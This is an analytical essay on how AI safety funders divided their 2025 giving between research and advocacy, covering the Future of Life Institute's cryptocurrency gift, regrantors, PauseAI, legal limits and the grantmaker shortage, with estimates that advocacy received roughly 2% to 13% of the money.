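Manifund added up eight of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 grants, worth $7.08 million, which is about a quarter of what the institute gave away that year. The institute's *2025 Grants* is a selection, and the institute lists elsewhere the many other grants it made through calls for proposals. The $1 million for HITRECORD is therefore less than 4% of the money it granted that year.

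Two of the eight grants clearly pay for public communication. HITRECORD makes film and television projects about AI's effects, and "Unmasking AI" is a reporting project meant to raise awareness and change policy. Manifund gives only a range for the smaller grants, from $129,000 to $550,000, so the two total at least $1.1 million.

A broader count would add three projects that try to shape how people think about AI. Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) records $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". The other two are a Utah initiative on AI and religious faith and a Foresight Institute programme that promotes hopeful visions of the future. With these included, communication receives at most $2.7 million, or 38% of the money in the eight grants, compared with 16% on the narrow count.

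The two largest grants are harder to classify. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which received $2.3 million, does research and then promotes it. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received $1.95 million in general support, and its mission is to "shape policy, promote research, and build understanding" (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026). An estimator could reasonably file this second grant under any of those three activities, and the choice determines where 28% of the eight-grant total is counted.

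On the broad count, communication would get $10.2 million if the institute divided all $26.7 million as it divided the eight grants. That is probably too high, because grants made through calls for proposals often pay for research. The estimate for 2025 is therefore $1.1 million to $10.2 million.

### What the cryptocurrency gift was worth

The institute did little fundraising in 2025 and paid for most of its work from its reserves. Much of that money came from a May 2021 gift of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. Bordelon (2024) reported in Politico, in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, that the institute valued the gift at $665.8 million. It had $2.4 million in assets at the start of 2021.

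The institute never had that much to spend. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects the institute's tax returns, shows contributions of $670.5 million in 2021 and a loss of $123.6 million on selling assets. Most of the contributions besides Buterin's gift were probably the $4 million from Elon Musk's foundation that Fortune (2022) reported. The institute lost another $150.8 million on investments in 2022, according to accounts it filed with the German parliament's lobbying register. It owned little besides Buterin's gift, so nearly all of that loss must have come out of the gift. Subtracting both losses leaves about $391 million, or 59% of the gift's original value.

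In 2022 the institute also recorded $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations, which left it with $11.6 million. But its spokesperson told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the money had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets.

Two of the likely recipients are sister organisations. The Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, shares directors with the institute. Its 2022 tax return, republished by Siviq, shows that it received $162.6 million from related organisations, passed $10 million to a donor-advised fund and still held $147.7 million at the end of the year. The Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organisations, received $25.0 million that year, according to Cause IQ. If all this money came from the institute, the two received about half of the $372.7 million.

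Some of the money has since come back to the institute. In 2024 it received $21.05 million in investments, and only $86,620 of the contributions on its tax return are listed as coming from ordinary donors. The investments almost certainly came from a related organisation, since the institute does not accept government money. Anyone who adds up gifts to AI safety could therefore count the same dollars three times, as Buterin's donation in 2021, the institute's grant in 2022 and the institute's income in 2024. Users of Manifund's Trace database risk this error because it draws on the tax returns of both the institute and the Lightcone Foundation.

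If the gift were counted in a single year, it would dwarf all other funding. Its value in 2021 is about twice the $336 million that McAleese counted from Open Philanthropy for AI safety in all years up to early 2025. The grants booked in 2022 are five times the total of Open Philanthropy's AI list for that year. Anyone who classed the institute as an advocacy group would conclude that advocacy received most of the money in both years, although hardly any of it had yet paid for a campaign.

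Counting the money when the institute spends it avoids this problem. Excluding the 2022 grants, the institute spent about $102 million from 2021 to 2025, including $46.2 million in 2025. Most of this money must have come from Buterin's gift. Counted this way, his 2021 donation is one of the largest sources of money for public communication in 2025, but a list of that year's donors would omit it.

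### Journalism, film and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism received $783,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving, for a total of more than $1.78 million. The Future of Life Institute also supported it, but the institute's 2024 tax return doesn't show how much Tarbell received. The return lists one payment of $2.47 million to a community foundation, to be shared by Tarbell, the advocacy group Encode, the Elders (a group of former world leaders), the Collective Intelligence Project, and university research on nuclear war. Some of that money was for work unrelated to AI.

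The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has turned to public communication. In September 2025 two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Someone tallying grants would naturally label the $15.6 million that a cryptocurrency donor gave the institute in 2021 as technical, but any of that money still unspent by 2025 may have paid for advocacy.

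Small grants with specific titles are much easier to sort. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* itemises about $2.0 million that its regrantors handed out between April 2025 and June 2026. The communication projects are:

| Project | Amount |
|---|---|
| Feature film about people gradually losing influence to AI | $100,000 |
| Fellowship for new bloggers on AI | $70,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $28,000 |
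| AI safety TikTok channel | $11,000 |
| *Making God*, a documentary | $10,000 |
| Musical about AI safety | $10,000 |
| Persuasion campaign for a US-China treaty on AI | $10,000 |
| Evitable, a new public-facing nonprofit | $5,000 |
| Videos on AI news and extinction risk | $2,000 |

These add up to $246,000, or 12% of the money. Adding AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations and demonstrations of AI, raises the share to 17%. The regrantors are a few individuals with their own tastes, so the percentage is weak evidence about large funders. But much of the work on the list is cheap. The TikTok channel, for example, cost less than 1% as much as the North Carolina advertising.

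### Protest groups

In July 2023 a Manifund regrantor gave $5,000 to Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI US. Three years later the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, a separate group. The figures show how quickly protest work went from small personal grants to support from a major funder, but they don't measure the growth of either group. The $1.5 million was only 2.4% of what the fund recommended that year.

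Public accounts are a poor guide to the years in between. According to ProPublica, American nonprofits with income below $50,000 need only notify the tax authorities that they still exist, and those with income below $200,000 and few assets may file a shorter return. In Britain, small companies can publish a balance sheet without showing income or spending, so a campaign group's accounts may show what it had left at the end of the year but not what it raised.

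Staff numbers give a rough estimate of PauseAI's spending in 2025. McAleese counted 20 full-time equivalents there. If half of them cost $50,000 each, including overheads, and the rest were volunteers, PauseAI spent $0.5 million that year. If all 20 cost $100,000 each, it spent $2.0 million. Even the higher figure is about a third of what the Future of Life Institute spent on media and outreach.

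Other funders have given little directly to groups of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 return lists only one grant to a 501(c)(4), which gave Future Coalition $25,000 (0.3% of the institute's grant money that year) to advocate "human-centered" AI. Encode also organises young people, but its share of the $2.47 million payment is unknown.

### Advocacy's share of giving in 2025

The table below totals the money for 2025. The low column includes only money for work that is clearly advocacy. The high column adds the full grant to every mixed organisation listed, as in the earlier sorting of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve largest AI recipients.

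| Millions of dollars | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, own communication | 5.8 | 10.3 |
| Future of Life Institute, grants for communication | 1.1 | 10.2 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Futures Project and Palisade Research | 0 | 4.8 |
| Manifund's regrantors | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| PauseAI groups | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| **Public communication and grassroots activism** | **9.4** | **29.4** |
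| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AI Policy Institute and Foundation for American Innovation | 0 | 2.4 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Global Shield and SeedAI | 0 | 3.9 |
| A fifth of giving by Longview, Macroscopic and the Tactical Opportunities Fund | 0 | 21.0 |
| **All advocacy** | **11.2** | **77.5** |

The funders in Manifund's table gave about $566 million in 2025, a figure that excludes the Future of Life Institute. Adding the institute's $46 million brings the total to about $612 million. Public communication and grassroots activism received between 1.5% and 5% of that total, and advocacy of all kinds received between 2% and 13%.

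The two largest entries in the high column are the least well supported. The $20 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation is Brodski's guess at its current spending, applied to 2025 and counted entirely as advocacy. The low figure counts only its registered lobbying. The high column also includes a fifth of the money from Longview, Macroscopic and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. That share is an assumption, because none of them publishes a split by activity. They may also have funded some of the groups in other rows, in which case the high column counts that money twice. Without these two entries, the high total falls to $36.5 million, or 6%.

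Other problems make advocacy's share look too small. The total includes Coefficient Giving's multi-year grants in full, while the Future of Life Institute's figures cover one year's spending. If Coefficient Giving's grants ran for two years on average and only half of each counted towards 2025, advocacy's share would be roughly 3% to 18%. The table also omits ControlAI, smaller recipients on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, and gifts from private donors who publish nothing. Public First Action is missing too, because it announced its money in 2026. Its $80 million is more than the total of the table's high column, so the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to 2026.

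In McAleese's headcount, advocacy organisations employed 7% of the people in the field in 2025. That share is within the range, but costs per person vary too much for the headcount to narrow it.

The evidence indicates that advocacy received well under a quarter of AI safety giving in 2025, and that communication received far more than protest did. It is too weak to show whether advocacy's share was closer to 3% or to 15%. The Future of Life Institute alone accounts for more than half of the spending counted in the low estimate, so a change in how it labels its spending could shift the estimate more than all the protest groups combined.

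## What the split shows about funders' priorities

Advocacy received somewhere between 2% and 13% of AI safety giving in 2025. The share could be this low because funders thought advocacy did little good, or because they valued it but could not legally pay for it, disliked the attention it brought them, found too few groups worth funding, or paid for it privately. There is some evidence for each explanation, and several could be true of the same funder.

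### A preference for research

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy came closest to stating a preference when he wrote in late 2024 that most of the funder's money for AI risk had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, not to advocating specific measures. He explained that the funder was unsure how large the risks were, which were most worrying, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving has likewise written that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back its early work on AI. These are reasons to fund research and talent first, so if they were the whole explanation, advocacy's share should grow as funders become surer of what they want governments to do.

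Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists nine examples of what the funder's AI grants have achieved, including tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks, public data on AI progress, and courses that trained over 4,500 people. None of the nine is a law, a campaign or a film, but the article was an appeal to new donors, so the funder may have picked uncontroversial examples. The article also says that public interest in AI has led to many promising advocacy and communications projects.

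Open Philanthropy's letter turning down the Center for AI Policy is evidence against the view that the funder had a low opinion of advocacy. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the lobbying group, published the letter. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that several advocacy organisations were now doing great work and that there were "not enough donors to fund them all". It set an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups because political sensitivities and tax treatment made money for them scarce. It also doubted the group's political skills and lobbying record. Refusal letters tend to be polite, but Open Philanthropy could have refused without saying that the field was short of donors.

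Funders also do not seem to have a common measure for comparing research with advocacy. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund suggested to Green-Lowe that they could count "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would count as 100 micro-dooms. The manager later concluded that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. Funders may therefore sincerely prefer research without having calculated that it does more good.

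### The grantmakers' backgrounds

If grantmakers rely on judgement, their own careers may influence their decisions. Campos and Schiff trace the field's technical emphasis to its first institutes, which saw controlling advanced AI as an extremely hard technical problem. They contrast this "elite-led project" with the climate and animal welfare movements, which early on framed their causes as social problems.

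In 2025 Green-Lowe tried to measure the grantmakers' political experience. He used LinkedIn and the funders' websites to look up the staff who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He counted someone as a political expert if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job persuading others to take a political position. Research on AI governance did not qualify. He counted borderline cases as half an expert and people with about a year's experience as 15% of one.

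He found one clear expert, five borderline cases and ten people with slight experience, which he weighted as equal to five experts in total. He put the number of people with research backgrounds at 19, or 3.8 per expert. The ratio depends heavily on the five borderline cases, some of whom Longview had apparently not yet hired.

| How the five borderline cases count | Political experts | Researchers | Researchers per expert |
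|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each group, as published | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| All as political experts | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.2 |
| All as researchers | 2.5 | 21.5 | 8.6 |

Researchers outnumber political experts in every row. Green-Lowe thought this explained why funders had made about three times as many research grants as advocacy grants. But funders who already preferred research would hire researchers, which would produce the same pattern. He judged the Survival and Flourishing Fund to have more political experience than most, and it seems to give a larger share of its money to advocacy than Coefficient Giving does. That fits his theory, but the two funders also have different donors, who face different legal limits.

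The census leaves out anonymous evaluators and the outside advisers whom funders consult. Green-Lowe argued that many of these advisers were junior, such as people on their first fellowship in Congress, and that staff could ignore them without consequences. Most of the funders he was judging had turned down his own group.

He sent a draft to all five funders a week before publishing it. Several people corrected facts, and one grantmaker warned that public complaints could make it harder to recruit people with political experience. He says nobody explained how the funders could judge political work without more political experts on staff.

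Open Philanthropy had already hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview was advertising for a policy specialist that June. In an undated job advertisement, *(Senior) Policy Advisor*, Open Philanthropy sought one or two people for its "U.S. AI policy engagement and advocacy work" and expected those who focused on grantmaking to direct $10 million to $30 million. Even the lower figure is close to the $11.2 million that went to clearly identifiable advocacy in 2025, so one or two hires could change the split considerably if they chose to fund advocacy.

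### Legal limits on foundations

Private foundations cannot pay a 501(c)(4) group to lobby, which pushes their money towards charities. Jaan Tallinn gives as an individual and faces no such rule, so we can use his giving to check how much the rule matters. According to an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, the fund gave $1.1 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.6 million to its lobbying arm, the Action Fund. The Action Fund's share of the pair's money was therefore 59% in 2024, and it rose to 73% in 2025.

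But the Action Fund's $772,000 was only about 2% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025, though some of the other grants also paid for advocacy. A donor that is free to fund lobbying does not necessarily devote a large share of its grants to it.

The law is an even weaker explanation for the small sums spent on public communication and protest, because charities may do both. It also does not completely stop funders from supporting 501(c)(4) groups, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which received $3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024.

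### Reputation and attention

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger (2024), reported in *An update from Good Ventures* that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was leaving some areas of work. Good Ventures said that these areas made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that the foundation, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the work. It also said that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many causes.

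In the comments under *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz called the term "PR risk" too narrow, because grants also took energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than money, and caused him stress. For example, he worried about retribution for his national political work. He also described a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz for backing Boudin, although the grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for him.

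A donor who expects this sort of blame has reason to avoid advocacy, since advocacy groups take public positions on disputed questions. Giving the money through someone else may not prevent the blame. Moskovitz once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker, but his staff persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for its choices.

However, most of the areas Good Ventures left were not advocacy. Commenters named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp, gene editing, and "digital minds" (the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally).

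Around the end of 2024, the same evaluator from the Survival and Flourishing Fund published a longer list of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- questions beyond keeping AI under control, such as digital sentience and how to regulate explosive economic growth
- the rationality community, including Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
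- outreach to high school students

The evaluator, who had grouped the areas without the funder's help, also listed work that Good Ventures was funding only partly or not at all. This included many think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear to be under American influence, and political campaigns, which foundations are not allowed to support. It also included technical groups like FAR.AI, which the evaluator thought were probably short of money partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire grantmakers.

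The evaluator guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. It estimated that, to get funded in the 2024 round, their projects had to do 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as projects that Good Ventures would support.

The list of exclusions suggests that reputation and politics affected the choice of organisations more than the choice of activities, since it includes technical researchers and school programmes as well as think tanks. But some of these exclusions reduce advocacy indirectly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, has since turned to public communication.

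Another reason Coefficient Giving has given for leaving some policy groups to other donors is that its money could weaken them. In October 2025 it argued that conservative groups benefit from having conservative funders, and groups working on European policy from having European ones, so Good Ventures was a poor fit for some organisations that might do influential work. Because of such gaps, Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It was trying to attract those donors, so the figure may be optimistic. But if it is roughly right, Good Ventures was leaving some of the best opportunities to others, and its grant list is a poor guide to what its advisers considered most valuable.

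Muehlhauser disputed that conservative policy work lacked money. He wrote in 2024 that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for it, but that years of searching had turned up only a few projects above the funder's bar. A critic replied that potential founders stayed away because they expected Good Ventures to refuse them. If so, concern about a donor's reputation could have caused what looked like a shortage of projects. Moskovitz accepted, from what critics told him, that his decisions had an unintended "chilling effect".

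### Too few projects or too few grantmakers

Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) argued that no significant project was working on most of the activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI. He wrote that this was mainly because funders received no promising applications for them. His examples included policy advice and advocacy in neglected countries, better security software for AI companies, and technology for verifying international treaties. To fill such gaps, his team would design a project, find a founder and persuade that person to take the money. This "active grantmaking" takes far more staff time than reviewing applications.

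Five months later, Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, shifted the emphasis to the shortage of grantmakers. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. The team had closed a call for proposals because it lacked the staff to run it alongside the search for founders.

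A commenter who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. The commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, among them Tarbell and Palisade Research, both of which do some public communication. The fund's temporary evaluators spend a month or two directing millions of dollars to such groups. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if the work is that easy, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing harm if it is hard.

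Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might want more varied funders, its extra projects might fall below the funding bar, Coefficient Giving might have funded it too recently to investigate again, or its renewal might be in a queue. He said most of his new staff's time would go to strategy and creating organisations, in areas including "strategic communications".

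Another commenter estimated that the field had about 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. At about ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would have fewer than three to review. A Coefficient Giving employee, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field with funding. The first commenter was not convinced.

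Manifund counted 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI teams. If they direct $1 billion this year, that is about $23 million each, less than Muehlhauser expected a newcomer to direct. By mid-October the funder's website listed no open jobs. Coefficient Giving may have filled its vacancies, or it may have had too few managers to take on more recruits, a limit Muehlhauser had mentioned.

A shortage of grantmakers favours large grants over small ones, though it doesn't obviously favour research over advocacy. Suppose a grantmaker has time to investigate only one of two grants, $70 million to a research group or $1.5 million to a protest group, and a dollar does five times as much good at the protest group. The research grant still does more than nine times as much good in total, so a funder with plenty of money and little time would choose it. Large research groups can therefore receive most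 of the money even when their funder believes each advocacy dollar does more good.

Staff time limits some grants more than others. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said it had simplified its approvals, so that a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its investigator. It approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It still described staff time as the main limit on its work and expected to keep refusing many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. The four large grants it used to illustrate its growth were all for research, data, or bringing mathematicians into the field.

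### Gifts that nobody publishes

Advocacy's true share could be larger if private donors pay for it without publishing their grants. By late 2025 Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that his organisation had in the previous year helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures. The money went to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently dropped. But he wrote that these donors declined most of the recommendations they received.

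Hidden gifts of tens of millions of dollars, spread across several causes and activities, would not be enough to change the overall picture. If known giving in 2025 was about $612 million, private donors would have needed to give another $101 million to advocacy to bring its share to a quarter, even using the high estimate of known advocacy spending. Using the low estimate, they would have needed to give $189 million.

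Advocacy's share may be different in the 2026 figures, because up to $60 million of what Public First Action has raised could be private gifts.

### What changed in 2026

Moskovitz put $29.03 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, 46% of the money recommended. In 2024 he had written about the rationality community, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore". According to Manifund, he also offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Oliver Habryka, who launched that platform, was one of his sharpest critics in 2024 and complained that Good Ventures had in effect blacklisted a whole community.

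Moskovitz may have changed his mind about some of this work, or he may be more comfortable when other donors share the responsibility. He said in 2024 that he wanted a wider group of funders to bear the costs. He shares them with Tallinn in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and Lightcone Commons has several funders. Either way, some of his money can now go to work that Good Ventures refuses to fund.

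Coefficient Giving also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. The hire suggests that the funder takes policy more seriously than before, but it does not show whether Watney will fund think tanks, lobbyists or both. The funder has not said how much money he will direct.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund became more cautious in the same year. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs its grant process, said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. It also did not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. According to Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Corp's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications the evaluators had recommended did not go forward. In October the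 fund withdrew a recommendation for one person because of their public statements, although an earlier, faster grant had already been paid.

Survival and Flourishing Corp's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes how SFC sought advice on disputed grants. SFC asked nine organisations to review 30 to 35 proposals, a large number for a round that ended with 115 grants, and to give a positive opinion, a negative one or none. The opinions were not binding, though early messages had wrongly presented the panel as able to veto grants.

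Four members agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of them had received recommendations from the fund in 2025. Organisations already working in an area know its risks, but they may compete with the applicants for money. Only Survival and Flourishing Corp's staff and the donors can see each organisation's opinions, so outsiders can't check whether competition affected the results.

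These conditions probably affect campaigners more than laboratories, because campaigners set out to influence public debate. They did not exclude protest altogether, since the same round recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global. The organisation expects to object to more grants, and to consult the panel more often, if AI causes more disorder. Advocacy groups could then find it harder to get money from this fund just as public concern about AI is growing.

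### The next dollar

A funder's split for a whole year doesn't show how it would divide a little more money. Technical research received 27% of Coefficient Giving's reported spending on technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and 45% in 2025, but it received 61% of the increase between those years. Someone who used the 2024 share to predict technical research's share of the increase would have guessed less than half the actual figure.

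The same could happen with advocacy, in either direction. A funder might give $95 million to research and $5 million to the only advocacy groups it considers good enough. If a strong new group then asks for $8 million, the funder might spend most of its next $10 million on that group. Another funder might already give 20% of its budget to advocacy and see nothing more there that it wants to support, so all its extra money would go to research.

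One donor's spending can also depend on what others give. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If a policy group will accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, and Good Ventures is willing to give that much, each new dollar from someone else lets Good Ventures give one more. A small grant to such a group may therefore reflect a lack of other donors rather than a low opinion of its work.

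Records of refused applications would be better evidence of funders' priorities than totals are, provided they included the reasons for refusal. If funders rated research and advocacy proposals equally but refused advocacy more often, the cause would more likely be legal limits or concern for reputation. If advocacy proposals scored lower, the cause would more likely be the funders' judgement of their value, though biased scoring could produce the same result. If very few advocacy groups applied, a shortage of projects would be a more convincing explanation, unless groups had decided not to apply because they expected to be refused.

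Some of these records may not exist. Green-Lowe found no numerical scores in the replies his group received from funders, and Open Philanthropy said it weighed its published criteria "holistically". Green-Lowe wanted funders to score applications against written standards. One grantmaker objected that groups would then try to raise their scores in unhelpful ways, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

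Funding thresholds would show how good a proposal has to be to receive money. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5. The average score needed for approval was between 2.0 and 2.5, and the fund later raised it to 2.9. The fund also published examples of what it would support at different budget sizes. According to Green-Lowe, most of the 20 examples involved research and none was direct political advocacy. These examples are better evidence of a preference for research than the fund's past totals, although they were hypothetical.

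After its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed the organisations that would have received more if it had given away another $5 million or $10 million. The evaluator who described the list warned that evaluators had put less thought into those extra amounts. But evaluators already estimate the value of each further dollar as part of the fund's method, so the fund could publish similar lists every year, sorted by activity.

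Private grants are the hardest to include, because donors often have good reasons to stay anonymous. An adviser that works with many donors could still publish their combined giving to each of research, lobbying and public communication without naming any of them. Coefficient Giving, which advises more than 20 donors, is well placed to do this.
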